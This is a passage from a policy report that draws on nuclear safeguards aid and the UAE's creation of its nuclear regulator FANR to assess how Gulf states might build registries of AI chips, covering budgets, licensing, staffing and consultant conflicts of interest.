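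These findings come from the Commission's own summary, in a document that argues for continuing the programme, so the favorable ones deserve some caution. The ten-year delay is more credible because the Commission had no reason to exaggerate it.

American assessments have varied more. In 2008 the White House budget office gave the programme that then included safeguards assistance its top rating, "Effective", although the office's *National Nuclear Security Administration* suggested better management of programme information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was less impressed with the National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA's) nonproliferation work as a whole. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) compared five years of budget requests with performance reports and spending data, and found that NNSA spent only about half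 of the available funds each year. At the end of fiscal year 2010, about $1.8 billion of $3.6 billion was unspent, though NNSA had already committed most of it to future work.

Six years later, GAO examined four of the office's 13 subprogrammes. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2017), none of the four had a schedule or cost estimate for its whole planned life, or measured its performance against one. In a letter quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2017), NNSA's head, Frank Klotz, replied that work with foreign governments is so uncertain that any estimate would be too broad to be useful. NNSA changed its policy in March 2018 to require estimates "when appropriate", but managers can still omit one if they document that the uncertainty makes it pointless. GAO accepted this and closed its recommendation.

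Klotz had a point, because the US government cannot control when another country's parliament passes a law. A donor can still estimate the cost of a course, a database and three years of upkeep, and say which laws have to pass first.

GAO's auditors relied on documents and interviews with US officials. This can reveal poor management, but not whether a foreign regulator keeps better books.

### Vietnam since 2007

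Vietnam shows how long one of these partnerships can take. NNSA began working with the country's state nuclear research institute and regulator in 2007. They worked on radiation protection, research reactor operations, radioactive waste, the SSAC and preparation for the additional protocol.

Vietnam brought the protocol into force in 2012. American advice probably helped, but Vietnam was then planning its first nuclear power plants and would have needed to reassure suppliers anyway. Around 2014, seven years into the partnership, the partners were still working on the basic functions of a safeguards authority, and NNSA's plans for the next two years covered safeguards information management, national inspections and a new safeguards laboratory.

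In 2016 Vietnam abandoned its planned nuclear power plants, and so had much less need for people who could account for nuclear fuel. The European Commission lists a partner losing interest in nuclear energy among the risks to its own programme. Vietnam revived its plans in 2024 and now needs those skills again. IAEA officials can see from Vietnam's reports how much of the early training has lasted, but states' reports are confidential.

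The same NNSA plan listed Timor-Leste, Laos, Cambodia and Bangladesh as new partners for 2014–2015. Laos and Cambodia attended the Yangon workshop in 2017. Bangladesh did not enter COMPASS until 2024, about a decade after NNSA had hoped to begin working with it. That pace is acceptable for a country whose first reactor is ten years away, but it would be far too slow for chips.

### Staff, upkeep and overlapping donors

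If an agency sends ten people on a course and loses 15 percent of its staff a year, four or five of the ten will be left after five years, and two after ten. The 15 percent is an assumption, and a chip agency competing with data-center employers could easily lose more. When an EU project takes more than ten years, most of the officials who asked for it may have left before it ends.

When trained officials keep leaving, more courses only postpone the problem. Britain's help with a national training plan was a better solution because it prepared the partner to train its own recruits. Online exercises also help, since new officials can take them without waiting for the next foreign visit. The IAEA loses experienced staff too, and Britain has developed 3D models of important nuclear sites for it, partly to preserve what departing inspectors know. For a data center, a floor plan with the racks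 marked and a log of past discrepancies would serve much the same purpose at little cost.

Equipment poses a different problem, because a donor can buy it once but somebody has to maintain it every year. The clearest response comes from NNSA's work against nuclear smuggling, a related programme that gives radiation detectors to foreign police and border forces. The programme used to install large monitors that vehicles drive through, but according to *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal year 2027, it now favors equipment for use away from official crossings, which typically costs a fifth as much to deploy and less to run. Partners must take over operation and maintenance quickly and share information about what they detect. American experts return to check that the systems still work.

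Those conditions would suit a chip registry. A donor could supply the database if the host agrees to fund its upkeep from a set date and report unexplained discrepancies. Software upkeep is easy to underfund because the yearly bill looks small beside the cost of building the software, but a registry that nobody updates for new chip models will soon be useless.

Even well-maintained systems depend on good relations between donor and host. NNSA upgraded security at dozens of Russian nuclear sites and provided equipment to track and account for material. The work was still incomplete when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014, after which cooperation shrank drastically. A host state that relied on American engineers to run its chip registry would likewise risk losing their help if relations soured.

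Donors can also get in one another's way. GAO's 2011 audit covered 21 programmes to prevent or detect nuclear smuggling abroad, run by five agencies of a single donor country, the United States. The EU's evaluators recommended paying the IAEA to carry out projects only where it has unique expertise, adds value or can do the work more cheaply. Cooperation between the EU and the IAEA seems to have been mixed. The European Commission called it effective in its 2025 summary of the evaluation, but stressed in another account that it needed improvement.

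The British programme avoids much of the overlap because the IAEA writes a proposal for each task, which Britain accepts or declines according to its own skills and priorities. Twenty-three other countries run support programmes for the IAEA, so a single list of needs saves donors a lot of guesswork. For chips, the host state would have to write that list itself, since no international agency is in a position to do it. Without a list, donors may duplicate introductory workshops while none of them provides a database.

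### The budgets of 2025 and 2026

The American foreign-aid cuts of 2025 fell mainly on the US Agency for International Development and on State Department grants. INSEP avoided the worst of the cuts because Congress funds NNSA's nonproliferation work through the annual energy and water bill (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

A stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on 15 March 2025 reduced the nonproliferation budget of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). An analysis cited in Arms Control Association's *Congress Cuts NNSA Nonproliferation Budget* predicted effects on smuggling detection, export controls and reactor conversion, among other work, but did not mention safeguards training. The administration then requested $2.285 billion for fiscal year 2026, 4.6 percent less than in 2025. Former NNSA official Corey Hinderstein, quoted in Exchange Monitor's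 *Morning Briefing* (2025), called cutting nonproliferation while increasing spending on weapons a "recipe for national security failure". Congress restored most of the proposed cut.

| NNSA budget, $ million | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nonproliferation work | 2,396.0 | 2,367.0 | 2,389.6 |
| Nonproliferation and arms control | 227.0 | 212.0 | 214.5 |
| – of which monitoring and verification | 118.1 | 102.8 | 104.0 |
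| International nuclear security | 64.7 | 86.0 | 61.0 |
| Smuggling detection | 181.3 | 181.3 | 136.5 |

The International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program (INSEP) has no budget line of its own. The US Department of Energy describes its work helping partner countries control their nuclear material under the budget line for monitoring and verification, which fell by 13 percent in 2026. That line also pays for monitoring Iran and for refurbishing a facility that tests ways to verify warheads, so its $103 million is a loose upper limit on what partner countries receive. The department says it requested much less for nuclear security and smuggling detection in 2027 because it will still be spending extra money from 2026.

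The purpose of the aid has changed more than its amount. The 2027 request mentions avoiding "financial dependencies on the United States" and calls for foreign partners to pay more of the cost of nuclear security. It also presents safeguards as a way to support American reactor exports, and says NNSA is helping to negotiate 20 new nuclear cooperation agreements, which US law requires before major sales. An administration with these priorities might well fund help with chip registries, provided the recipients buy American chips.

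The EU's budget for nuclear cooperation runs to the end of 2027. In September 2025 the Commission proposed merging the programme from 2028 with the fund for dismantling the EU's own disused nuclear laboratories. Safeguards assistance remains one of the stated objectives. But the Commission's review of the dismantling work found that delays raise its costs, so foreign partners may have to compete for money with overdue clean-up projects in the EU.

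Voluntary funding is a further risk for COMPASS. GAO found that unreliable funding affected planning, staffing and the sustainability of projects in the IAEA's nuclear security division, which relies heavily on voluntary contributions.

### Whether Gulf states need the money

These sums are tiny for the Gulf states. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100-equivalent, three years of funding for the British programme would buy about 200 chips. The EU's €300 million, which covers all its nuclear cooperation for seven years, would buy about 11,000, enough for one 10-megawatt data center. Saudi Arabia and the UAE could pay for a registry out of the budget of a single large site.

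Donors do not treat the Gulf states as needy. EU law gives priority to membership candidates and neighboring countries, according to the European Union, and the Commission currently lists none of the six Gulf Cooperation Council states as a partner. American help to Saudi Arabia has included a four-day course in Riyadh in February 2014, where US specialists taught participants to recognize commercial goods with weapons uses, according to NNSA's *Elementary! A Nuclear Forensics Workshop Teaches Vital Skills to International Practitioners*.

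A Gulf chip agency would need foreign experts who have reconciled large inventories and know how operators hide mistakes, and a foreign government that will vouch for their work. It can hire the experts on the open market, but government backing is harder to buy, partly because of US law. GAO noted in 2011 that a US agency needs specific authority from Congress before it can spend money donated by a foreign government. Only four of NNSA's seven nonproliferation programmes had that authority, and the one responsible for safeguards assistance did not.

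A Gulf government that offered to pay the US Commerce Department to help build its registry could run into the same obstacle. It could pay a private firm instead, but American export officials may trust a registry less if its reviewers work for the state under review. Congress could remove the obstacle with a short clause that lets the department accept payment for such work, at very little cost to the US budget.

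Malaysia has less money to spare, and its nuclear regulator has already made good use of outside help. A modest grant for the first census and the database could help, as long as the government creates permanent posts for the people who will run them.

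## How the UAE built a nuclear regulator

The UAE has already built one regulator with help from foreign experts and governments. In 2008 it had no nuclear power plant, and five bodies regulated medical and industrial radiation. Today a single regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), oversees four large reactors at Barakah in western Abu Dhabi and keeps the country's accounts of nuclear material.

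### The policy, the law and the first licences

In April 2008 the government published a nuclear policy that promised openness and close cooperation with the IAEA. The policy also renounced uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, the two processes that can produce material for weapons. The government then sent a draft nuclear law to the IAEA, France, South Korea, Russia and the United States for comment. The president issued the law in September 2009, 17 months after the policy.

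The law created FANR and gave it strong powers, described in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011). Only FANR can license nuclear and radiation work, and working without a licence is an offence. Its inspectors may enter a site at any time. Operators must give FANR any information it considers necessary, including trade secrets and details of their suppliers. A similar clause for chips would let officials read a data center's hardware database and purchase contracts, which the owner might otherwise refuse to show.

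The law also keeps FANR apart from the nuclear industry. Board members may not take part in any activity that FANR regulates, and the chairman reports to the Minister of Presidential Affairs, who does not run energy policy. The Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), the state company that owns Barakah, was created in December 2009, three months after the law. Four days later, ENEC announced that a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation would build the four reactors. But evaluating the bids had taken a year, so the project was well under way before it had a regulator.

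FANR issued its first licence, for selecting a site, in February 2010. It had no regulation for such a licence, so it told ENEC in a letter what the application should contain. It did the same for two more licences that July, one to prepare the ground and one to manufacture parts that take a long time to build, such as the reactor vessels. Detailed regulations followed. *Establishing a Regulatory Process, Participants and Rules* (Viktorsson, 2012), a set of slides by FANR's deputy head for operations, lists 14. By March 2015 there were 21, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE preparing for the era of Nuclear Power Supply* (2015).

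A chip agency could start just as simply. Once a statute lets it demand information, it only needs to send each data center a letter in the first year requesting its chips' serial numbers. The agency can write the rules on replacements and transfers after it sees the operators' replies.

### How a new body reviewed thousands of pages

ENEC submitted a 9,000-page application to build the first two reactors in December 2010, when FANR was 15 months old. A 14,000-page application to operate them followed in 2015, when FANR had much more experience.

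FANR managed the construction review largely by reusing South Korean work. The Barakah reactors follow the design of Shin Kori 3 and 4, which the Korean regulator had already approved for construction. FANR obtained the safety evaluations from the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS), which does the regulator's technical reviews, and sorted every part of ENEC's safety report into two categories.

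Reviewers could adopt the Korean conclusion if Korean requirements met FANR's own, KINS had explained its reasoning, and the plant's design and operation had not changed in a way that mattered for safety. About 60 percent of the report met these conditions. Reviewers could also ask KINS about the basis for its decisions.

FANR independently reviewed the other 40 percent, which covered new technology, parts that contributed heavily to the plant's overall risk, and anything that research or experience had cast doubt on since the Korean approval. It also covered local conditions, because Barakah has sandstorms and warmer cooling water than the Korean plant, and the UAE's electricity grid runs at a different frequency.

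A chip agency could divide its work in the same way. For new servers that go straight from the manufacturer to a large campus, it could start from the manufacturer's shipping list and check a sample. Its own staff could then focus on resales, second-hand chips and small sites, which the manufacturer knows little about.

A borrowed conclusion may rest on bad evidence. In 2013 South Korean officials found forged test certificates for cables at several reactors, including Shin Kori 3 and 4. An agency that relies on someone else's records needs to hear about such problems quickly. The IAEA's reviewers had recognized part of this risk in 2011, when they recommended that FANR write a procedure for passing on lessons from Korea and elsewhere.

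Outside firms did much of the remaining work. FANR hired three groups of technical consultants, including French, German and Finnish safety organizations, and divided the review into seven packages. A FANR employee led each package, with a consultant as counterpart. The consultants drafted the evaluations, FANR's staff checked and revised them, and the board made the final decision. The contracts required consultants to disclose any conflict of interest immediately.

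Estimates of the labor the review took differ widely. The IAEA team put the consultants' share at about 18 person-years, half of the total, which implies about 36 altogether. Viktorsson gives a total of more than 150 person-years. FANR had about 30 technical reviewers on the application, who could have supplied 45 person-years in 18 months. Adding the consultants' 18 would bring the total to about 63. Extra work after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 may explain some of the gap, and the higher figure may include support staff.

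FANR also signed cooperation agreements with the Korean regulator KINS in May 2010, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that August and Finland's regulator in November 2011. A separate agreement with the Korean institute responsible for safeguards and export control covered nuclear material accounting. *UAE Nuclear Regulatory Approach, a role model for highest standards of safety* (Viktorsson, 2019) describes the Korean agreements as particularly important because they let FANR build on the licensing of the reference plant. The IAEA also provided training, including a dozen courses and workshops in 2012.

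### What the IAEA's reviewers praised and criticised

In December 2011, a year into the construction review, thirteen senior experts from twelve countries spent ten days examining FANR at the UAE's request. Their leader, Carl-Magnus Larsson of Australia, said in an IAEA statement that the team was impressed by how quickly the country had built its system. The reviewers called FANR's self-assessment a model for other countries and praised the agency for acting on the findings of earlier missions.

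They also liked that students on the national nuclear scholarship programme, who had to work for either FANR or ENEC for five years, could choose between them on comparable terms. A chip agency could use the same arrangement to compete with data-center employers for new graduates.

Most of the criticisms were about matters outside the reactor project. The UAE had no national policy on radioactive waste, and it was unclear which organization would do what in an emergency. A company could appeal a decision by FANR's board only to the board itself. The reviewers also wanted a plan to develop more Emirati experts. FANR had approved a hospital's radiotherapy machine before any inspector had seen the installation, which the team said "was not good practice". The equivalent for chips would be registering a data hall from its paperwork alone.

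The review team worried most about the timetable. ENEC wanted to pour the first concrete on 1 July 2012, and the team asked FANR's managers what would happen if they were not satisfied by then. They replied that safety would come first. The team judged FANR's independence "high and satisfactory", but it relied mainly on the law and on interviews because FANR had not yet needed to delay the project.

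One of the thirteen reviewers worked for KINS, whose conclusions FANR was adopting. Such overlap is unsurprising in a small profession. Despite this tie, the team reported that KINS appeared to be providing a service to ENEC as well, and warned FANR to watch for conflicts of interest.

FANR approved construction on 17 July 2012, 16 days after ENEC's target date. The approval may have come so close to the target because of good planning or because the schedule put pressure on the reviewers, and the dates alone cannot show which.

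A smaller team returned in early 2015 and found that FANR and the government had dealt with 43 of the 48 findings, according to the IAEA (2015). The waste policy was still missing more than three years after the first team asked for it "in the shortest timeframe". The government also hadn't finished its system of administrative fines. FANR could suspend a licence or refer a serious offence for prosecution, but both are drastic responses to a late report. Most offences against a chip registry would be late or careless reports, so a chip law should include a scale of fines from the start.

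Emergency planning improved more slowly. The IAEA reviewed it separately in 2015, and a follow-up mission found that the UAE had carried out most of the recommendations, according to World Nuclear News' *UAE enhances nuclear emergency preparedness*.

The 2011 review is public, unlike most reports on nuclear accounting, and it includes the embarrassing episode with the radiotherapy machine. The nuclear law requires FANR to give the public access to its licences and inspection results, except for confidential and security matters. FANR also published its safety evaluations for the construction of all four reactors.

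### From construction to four working reactors

FANR took almost five years to review the first operating licence application. It made more than 185 inspections and about 2,000 requests for further information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*. ENEC's *FANR, Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant, Unit 1 Operating License* gives over 310 inspections, but that figure includes visits to the United States and South Korea and appears to run into 2021.

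FANR licensed Unit 1 in February 2020, and its inspectors then worked around the clock while the operator loaded fuel and raised the reactor's power, as officials had promised in The National. FANR had received a second 14,000-page application, for Units 3 and 4, in 2017. It made more than 170 further inspections before licensing Unit 4 in November 2023, according to The National's *UAE's Barakah nuclear plant closer to full operation after licence issued* (2023).

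All four reactors started late. The planned years below come from Al Tamimi & Company, and the actual dates come from World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026).

| Reactor | Planned commercial operation | Actual commercial operation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2017 | April 2021 |
| Unit 2 | 2018 | March 2022 |
| Unit 3 | 2019 | February 2023 |
| Unit 4 | 2020 | September 2024 |

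The delay shows that FANR did not approve the plant just to meet the timetable, but it does not prove that FANR stood up to ENEC. FANR did not certify the first group of reactor operators until July 2019, so Unit 1 had no qualified crew in 2017 and could not have opened then even if FANR had been satisfied with the reactor. There is no public sign that FANR ever refused a licence that ENEC was ready to use.

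FANR faced a harder test in May 2026, when a drone strike started a fire in a generator outside the plant's inner perimeter and Unit 3 lost its outside power supply and switched to emergency diesel generators. That autumn, a six-member IAEA team concluded that FANR had overseen the response effectively, but recommended better coordination between the organizations involved. The UAE had invited this team too, but the team was reviewing the response to a real emergency, which FANR could not have rehearsed in detail.

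Data centers can also burn. After a fire, an owner who had already sold chips illegally could claim that they had been in the building. The agency would need a recent count, stored elsewhere, to dispute the claim.

### Keeping the nuclear accounts

FANR runs the UAE's state system of accounting and control, and its safeguards department inspects the companies that hold nuclear material. The accounting rules were in place by 2012, eight years before the first reactor received its operating licence. In 2014 the UAE hosted an IAEA review of the system (UAE Mission to the IAEA, *UAE Hosts IAEA Occupational Radiation Protection Appraisal Service mission*, 2015).

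FANR also had to establish an opening balance, so it compiled a register of all nuclear material in the country, with its holders and users, and sent the inventory to the IAEA. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA verifies UAE nuclear material inventory*, inspectors checked the inventory at Barakah and at other places that use small amounts of nuclear material, and confirmed that it was correct and complete. A first census of chips would be the same job, but a chip agency would have far more data centers and resellers to visit than the UAE had holders of nuclear material.

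FANR's import controls may be its most useful model for chips. Hospitals and oil-service companies regularly import radioactive sources, and each import needs a permit. Before granting one, FANR checks that the user is licensed for that kind of source and that the delivery will not take the user over the licensed amount. Agreements with the federal and Dubai customs authorities help FANR enforce the rule.

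For chips, a data center could hold a licence for up to 10,000 processors, and each import permit could list the serial numbers in the shipment. The state would then have a record of which chips arrived, which an export permit cannot provide. A trading company without a data hall would have no licence, so it could not import chips in its own name.

FANR issued more than 1,600 import and export permits for radiation sources in 2025 and carried out 98 import and export inspections, according to Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026). Aletihad's *FANR highlights nuclear safety, security achievements in 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a single online platform that FANR launched the same year for importing and exporting nuclear and radioactive material. FANR spent more than two years developing its import and export rules. It was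 drafting a regulation on the import and export of nuclear material in November 2012 and was still working on import and export controls in March 2015.

FANR reported in February 2026 that it had made 36 inspections at Barakah, which took almost 1,300 person-days in total. That is roughly a year's work for six full-time inspectors, or about 36 person-days per inspection. The inspections covered safety, security and radiation protection as well as nuclear accounting, so only some of this time went on checking records or counting material. FANR separately reported 48 safeguards inspections for 2025, but did not say how long they took or how many were at Barakah.

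The best evidence that the accounts are sound comes from the IAEA. For 2025 it drew its "broader conclusion" about the UAE for the third year running, meaning that its inspectors were satisfied that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. The run began in 2023, about 13 years after the UAE ratified the additional protocol. FANR has since assisted Bangladesh through COMPASS, partly by reviewing the country's import and export controls.

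### Barakah compared with data centers

FANR had plenty of time to prepare, because almost 12 years passed between the UAE's nuclear policy and the first operating licence. A large data center takes about two years to build. If a host state took as long to pass a chip law as the UAE took to pass its nuclear law, it would have only seven months left before the chips arrived at a new data center, and existing data centers already have theirs.

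The comparison with FANR makes a chip registry look harder than it is. FANR spent most of those years on questions such as whether a reactor would stay cool after losing power, while a chip agency has to find out what is in a building and who owns it. FANR also issued its first licence only five months after the law passed. Time will be tight for a chip agency mainly if the legislature is slow or the agency waits for perfect rules.

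Barakah is also a single site, where FANR could station resident inspectors, while a chip agency would have to cover many sites, some of them small. FANR's licensing of hospitals, dentists and industrial companies is a closer comparison, and it went less smoothly. By late 2011 FANR had received 580 applications from them and issued 413 licences, but some groups had not fully responded to its invitation to apply. One proposal was to give dentists a shorter form.

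A firm with 200 chips may be as slow to respond to a regulator as a dentist with one X-ray machine, but a one-page form would give it less reason to delay. Inspectors would still have to choose which firms to visit. In 2025 FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator, issued about 1,770 licences to medical and other facilities but made only 227 inspections of facilities that use radiation sources.

At Barakah, FANR dealt with one builder, one reactor design and one state-owned company. Chip supply is also concentrated, since Nvidia makes most of the chips and could provide serial numbers for a large share of them. Ownership is the bigger difference. The UAE government owned ENEC and could order it to cooperate. Nobody can move a half-built reactor to a country with laxer rules, but a foreign hyperscaler can build its next data center elsewhere.

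Money was never a serious obstacle. FANR's budget follows a three-year plan, which the finance department examines in detail, and the IAEA's reviewers considered its funding sufficient in 2011. By then, FANR's board had approved a plan to raise most of the budget from licence fees. FANR's public briefings include figures for staff and inspections but not for spending. It had 245 employees in early 2026. Assuming each cost $150,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total would be about $37 million before consultants' fees, enough to buy roughly 1,200 H100-equivalents at 2025 prices. Fees could also cover a chip agency's costs, provided that the government sets them and the largest data centers cannot threaten to withhold them.

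A nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, signed in May 2009 and in force from that December, gave the UAE a further reason to keep its commitments. It made the UAE's promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel legally binding. If the UAE broke that promise, the United States could end cooperation and demand the return of what it had supplied. The United States would also not license nuclear exports under the agreement until the UAE had brought the additional protocol into force, which it did in December 2010. These terms mattered even though the builder was Korean, because the reactor design is based on American technology.

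The agreement probably deserves less credit for FANR than it often gets. The UAE had renounced enrichment and reprocessing a year before signing, and the terms dealt mainly with the risk of weapons, so they do not explain why FANR reviewed reactor safety carefully. They did make it harder for a later government to reverse the decision to renounce enrichment and reprocessing.

In one clause, the United States promised that the UAE's terms would be no worse than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. This clause would be worth copying for chips. A host state that accepted a strict chip registry could ask for the same assurance, so that a neighbor with looser records could not buy the same chips on easier terms.

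Washington might have more influence over chips than it had over reactors, because data-center owners want new processors every few years and each order gives the exporter another chance to ask for the chip accounts. The Barakah reactors' licences, by comparison, run for up to 60 years. An agreement on chips would have to name an inspector, since it could not rely on the IAEA.

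## Foreign staff and contractors in Gulf regulators

The UAE had never had a nuclear power plant, so its nuclear regulator, FANR, could not have opened with Emirati experts alone. It hired experienced foreigners, arranged to borrow others and paid consulting firms while it trained its own people. A chip agency in the Gulf would probably start the same way, and FANR's staff figures roughly indicate how long such an agency would depend on outsiders.

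### From expatriates to Emiratis

In November 2010, about a year after its creation, FANR had around 100 staff and relied on expatriate staff for nuclear expertise, as Viktorsson wrote in Nuclear Engineering International. By September 2011 it had 128 staff and many vacancies. The IAEA team that reviewed FANR that year accepted that foreigners had solved the immediate problem, but called their high proportion "a vulnerability".

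Neither account gives the number of Emirati staff. FANR presented a full breakdown at an IAEA conference in April 2016, which Corrina Thomson reported for a trade magazine. Later figures come from FANR's annual reports for 2018 and 2022 and from two press briefings. Emirates 24|7 and TRENDS MENA's *Emiratis make up 74% of Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation workforce* summarized the reports, and Rasheed's *76% of UAE’s nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis* and Aletihad covered the briefings.

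| Date | Staff | Emirati share | Emiratis | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | 202 | 62% | 125 | 77 |
| 2018 | 241 | 66% | about 159 | about 82 |
| 2022 | 248 | 74% | about 184 | about 64 |
| Early 2025 | 254 | 76% | about 193 | about 61 |
| February 2026 | 245 | 79% | about 194 | about 51 |

(After 2016 the last two columns are the published percentages multiplied out, so they could be off by one or two. In July 2022, partway through the year, the share was 72 percent.)

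The Emirati share of FANR's staff rose steadily, at first because the agency was growing and filled most of its new posts with Emiratis. Headcounts show that the number of foreigners did not fall between 2016 and 2018. It began to decline only after 2018, by four or five a year. Over the latest year, the number of Emiratis hardly changed, and their share rose because about ten foreigners left. A small chip agency with a fixed number of posts could not reach a national majority through growth as FANR did, and would have to replace foreigners one at a time.

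FANR also used to rely on foreigners more heavily for technical work than its overall staffing share suggested. In 2016 foreigners held only 7 of 42 administrative posts but 63 of the 146 posts in operations, the division that reviews and inspects nuclear facilities. That gap has since narrowed, and by February 2026 Emiratis made up 78 percent of nuclear inspectors, almost the same as their share of all staff. But FANR's published figures do not separate senior specialists from recent graduates, so the remaining 51 foreigners could still hold many of the posts that are hardest to fill.

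The post of director general was the last to pass to an Emirati. William Travers, a former executive at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the IAEA, ran FANR in its early years, and Viktorsson led it from 2015. In June 2026, nearly 17 years after FANR's creation, the UAE's president appointed an Emirati, Hamad Al Kaabi. Madhyamam's *UAE appoints Hamed Al Kaabi as nuclear regulator chief* reports that the appointment came by federal decree, whereas in 2010 and 2011 FANR's board was responsible for choosing the director general. The board has always consisted of UAE citizens, as the law requires, so Emiratis made the final decisions on licences, with foreigners advising them.

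An Emirati director is not necessarily more independent than a foreign one. Gulf News' *Long-time FANR architect takes helm of UAE nuclear regulatory body* describes Al Kaabi as personally involved in every key milestone of the UAE's nuclear energy programme. He had been the country's representative to the IAEA since 2008 and FANR's deputy chairman since 2009. He therefore has a lot of relevant experience, but a foreign director would have had less of a stake in the programme's reputation.

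### How FANR brought in expertise

Most of the foreigners in these figures were on FANR's payroll. Its senior staff generally came from countries with long-established nuclear regulators, and their work included mentoring young Emiratis. FANR has not published their cost. At an assumed $150,000 each, the 77 foreigners counted in 2016 would have cost about $11.6 million a year, and experienced specialists may well have cost more.

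Secondment, in which a foreign regulator lends its own employees, was a second way to bring in foreign staff. FANR planned to receive Korean staff this way from 2011. Seconded officials have jobs to return to, so they have less to fear from displeasing the host. The cost to the host depends on which government pays their salaries, and the lender can recall them.

FANR also used consulting firms. Lightbridge's *Consultancy Agreement* (2012) records that the American company began advising the future regulator in August 2008, 13 months before the nuclear law established FANR. Before the 2012 agreement, Lightbridge had also helped FANR write job descriptions and recruit staff. The agreement lists twelve tasks, including drafting regulations, designing the inspection programme and helping to account for nuclear material. FANR could also ask Lightbridge to place a senior employee in the regulator's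 office, under a FANR manager.

The contract is public only because Lightbridge sells shares in the United States and had to file it with the securities regulator. It treats even its own existence as confidential. Several of its terms would suit a chip agency:

- FANR owns everything the consultants write for it, and they must return its materials when the contract ends.
- No work starts without a written order, and each task has a maximum number of hours.
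- Lightbridge may not hire FANR's staff during the contract or for a year afterwards without FANR's consent.
- FANR can move some consultants onto its own payroll after three months' notice, for a fee based on their first year's pay.

The last term is weaker than it looks, because another line bars FANR from offering the consultants jobs without Lightbridge's permission. Before signing, a chip agency should settle whether it can hire its consultants, since the person who designs its database may be the one it most needs to keep.

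Lightbridge blacked out its prices, but its accounts set an upper limit on what FANR paid it. Its consulting revenue from all clients was $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2009 and $6.4 million in the same period of 2010 (Lightbridge). It had fallen to $2.8 million by 2012 and was $1.3 million in 2013, according to Lightbridge's *Form 10-Q*. The 2012 figure would have paid for about 25 employees at the same assumed $150,000 a year. FANR paid Lightbridge less than these totals, but it was also paying other firms.

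In June 2014, FANR hired Lightbridge again, this time with the British-based Lloyd's Register, to support inspections of the construction work. Lightbridge's *Consultancy Agreement* (2015) shows that the contract ran to the end of 2017 and that FANR could extend it by up to three years. FANR was therefore still paying for some foreign advice nine years after it first took any. The new contract kept the ban on poaching staff but had no arrangement for moving consultants onto FANR's payroll.

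### Training the replacements

In 2011 the UAE estimated that its nuclear programme would need 2,300 qualified people by 2020, but it had 166 students on its nuclear education programme at the time. FANR therefore had to train many recruits itself, and Viktorsson said in 2022 that experts were still hard to hire from outside.

Its main graduate scheme lasts a year. Gulf News' *Third batch of engineers, physicists complete one-year intensive development programme* describes one group that did four two-week rotations in different departments and visited nuclear and radiation facilities in France. Others have studied abroad on scholarships, including at the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety. An Emirati engineer completed nine months of safeguards training at the IAEA.

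FANR has trained staff in some skills with help from the company it regulates. Khaleej Times' *Young Emirati experts ensure future of nuclear energy sector* (2022) reports that eight FANR employees finished a 25-week course on running the Barakah reactors, held in cooperation with Nawah, the plant's operator. They probably could not have learned how that plant works anywhere else. Chip inspectors would likewise have to learn a hyperscaler's inventory system from the hyperscaler, but someone independent should teach them how to spot false entries.

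FANR has added qualified inspectors slowly. It had more than 80 at the end of 2021 and had qualified more than 90 by February 2026. It recruited 32 Emiratis in 2018 and 22 in 2022, yet its Emirati staff grew by only about 25 over those four years. If it hired 22 a year throughout, more than 60 Emiratis must have left, or roughly nine percent of them a year. This rough estimate uses only two years' recruitment figures, but it suggests that nationals leave too, and that a regulator has to keep training staff even after the foreigners have gone.

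The review of Barakah's third reactor is the best sign that the training worked. Emiratis made up 70 percent of the team that examined the application and carried out 120 inspections before FANR issued the operating licence in June 2022. The team's task was easier than its predecessors' because FANR had already licensed two reactors of the same design. A chip agency would likewise find it much easier to count the chips in a data hall the second time.

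### Pressure from the state and its companies

A foreigner whose job and right to live in the country depend on a government contract may hesitate to accuse a company the government owns. FANR could end either of its consulting contracts on 14 days' notice without giving a reason, and could have any individual consultant removed at once.

Research on foreign advisers in the region gives some support to this worry. In *Adviser to the King*, the political scientist Calvert Jones combined fieldwork with three experiments in the Gulf monarchies and found reason to doubt that experts make these governments more rational. She spent 19 months in the field, according to Maryland Today's *All the King's Consultants*. A University of Maryland summary of her work says that advisers often arrived ready to give frank advice but ended up censoring themselves.

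Her subjects came from top universities and global consulting firms and advised rulers. An inspector's task is narrower and backed by a law and a checklist, and it is easier to record that 150 chips are missing than to tell a king that his reform plan is bad. FANR's consultants also answered to FANR, so state-owned ENEC could not dismiss them, but this protected them only as long as FANR's own leaders wanted to hear bad news.

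National staff face pressure too. An Emirati who expects a long career in government may have more to lose from embarrassing a state company than a Finn who plans to go home in three years. There is no public case at FANR of either kind of employee being punished for a finding, so it is unclear which group is more willing to report problems. It would be sensible for a chip agency to give foreign inspectors fixed terms of several years, which managers could cut short only for stated reasons. It would also be sensible to send every chip count to the board unedited.

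### Firms with two clients

The conflict of interest among contractors is better documented. In January 2010, while advising the nuclear regulator FANR, Lightbridge also began working for ENEC, the company FANR regulates, under its *Nuclear Energy Consultancy Services Agreement* (2010). FANR and ENEC together provided most of Lightbridge's revenue that year (Lightbridge), so it had good reason to keep both happy.

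FANR knew about this and wrote rules for it. Under the 2012 contract, consultants who worked for FANR could not work for ENEC or its contractors, or share their work with colleagues who did, unless FANR agreed in writing. These rules separate people inside a firm but don't change where the firm's money comes from. A manager above both teams would still know which client was worth more.

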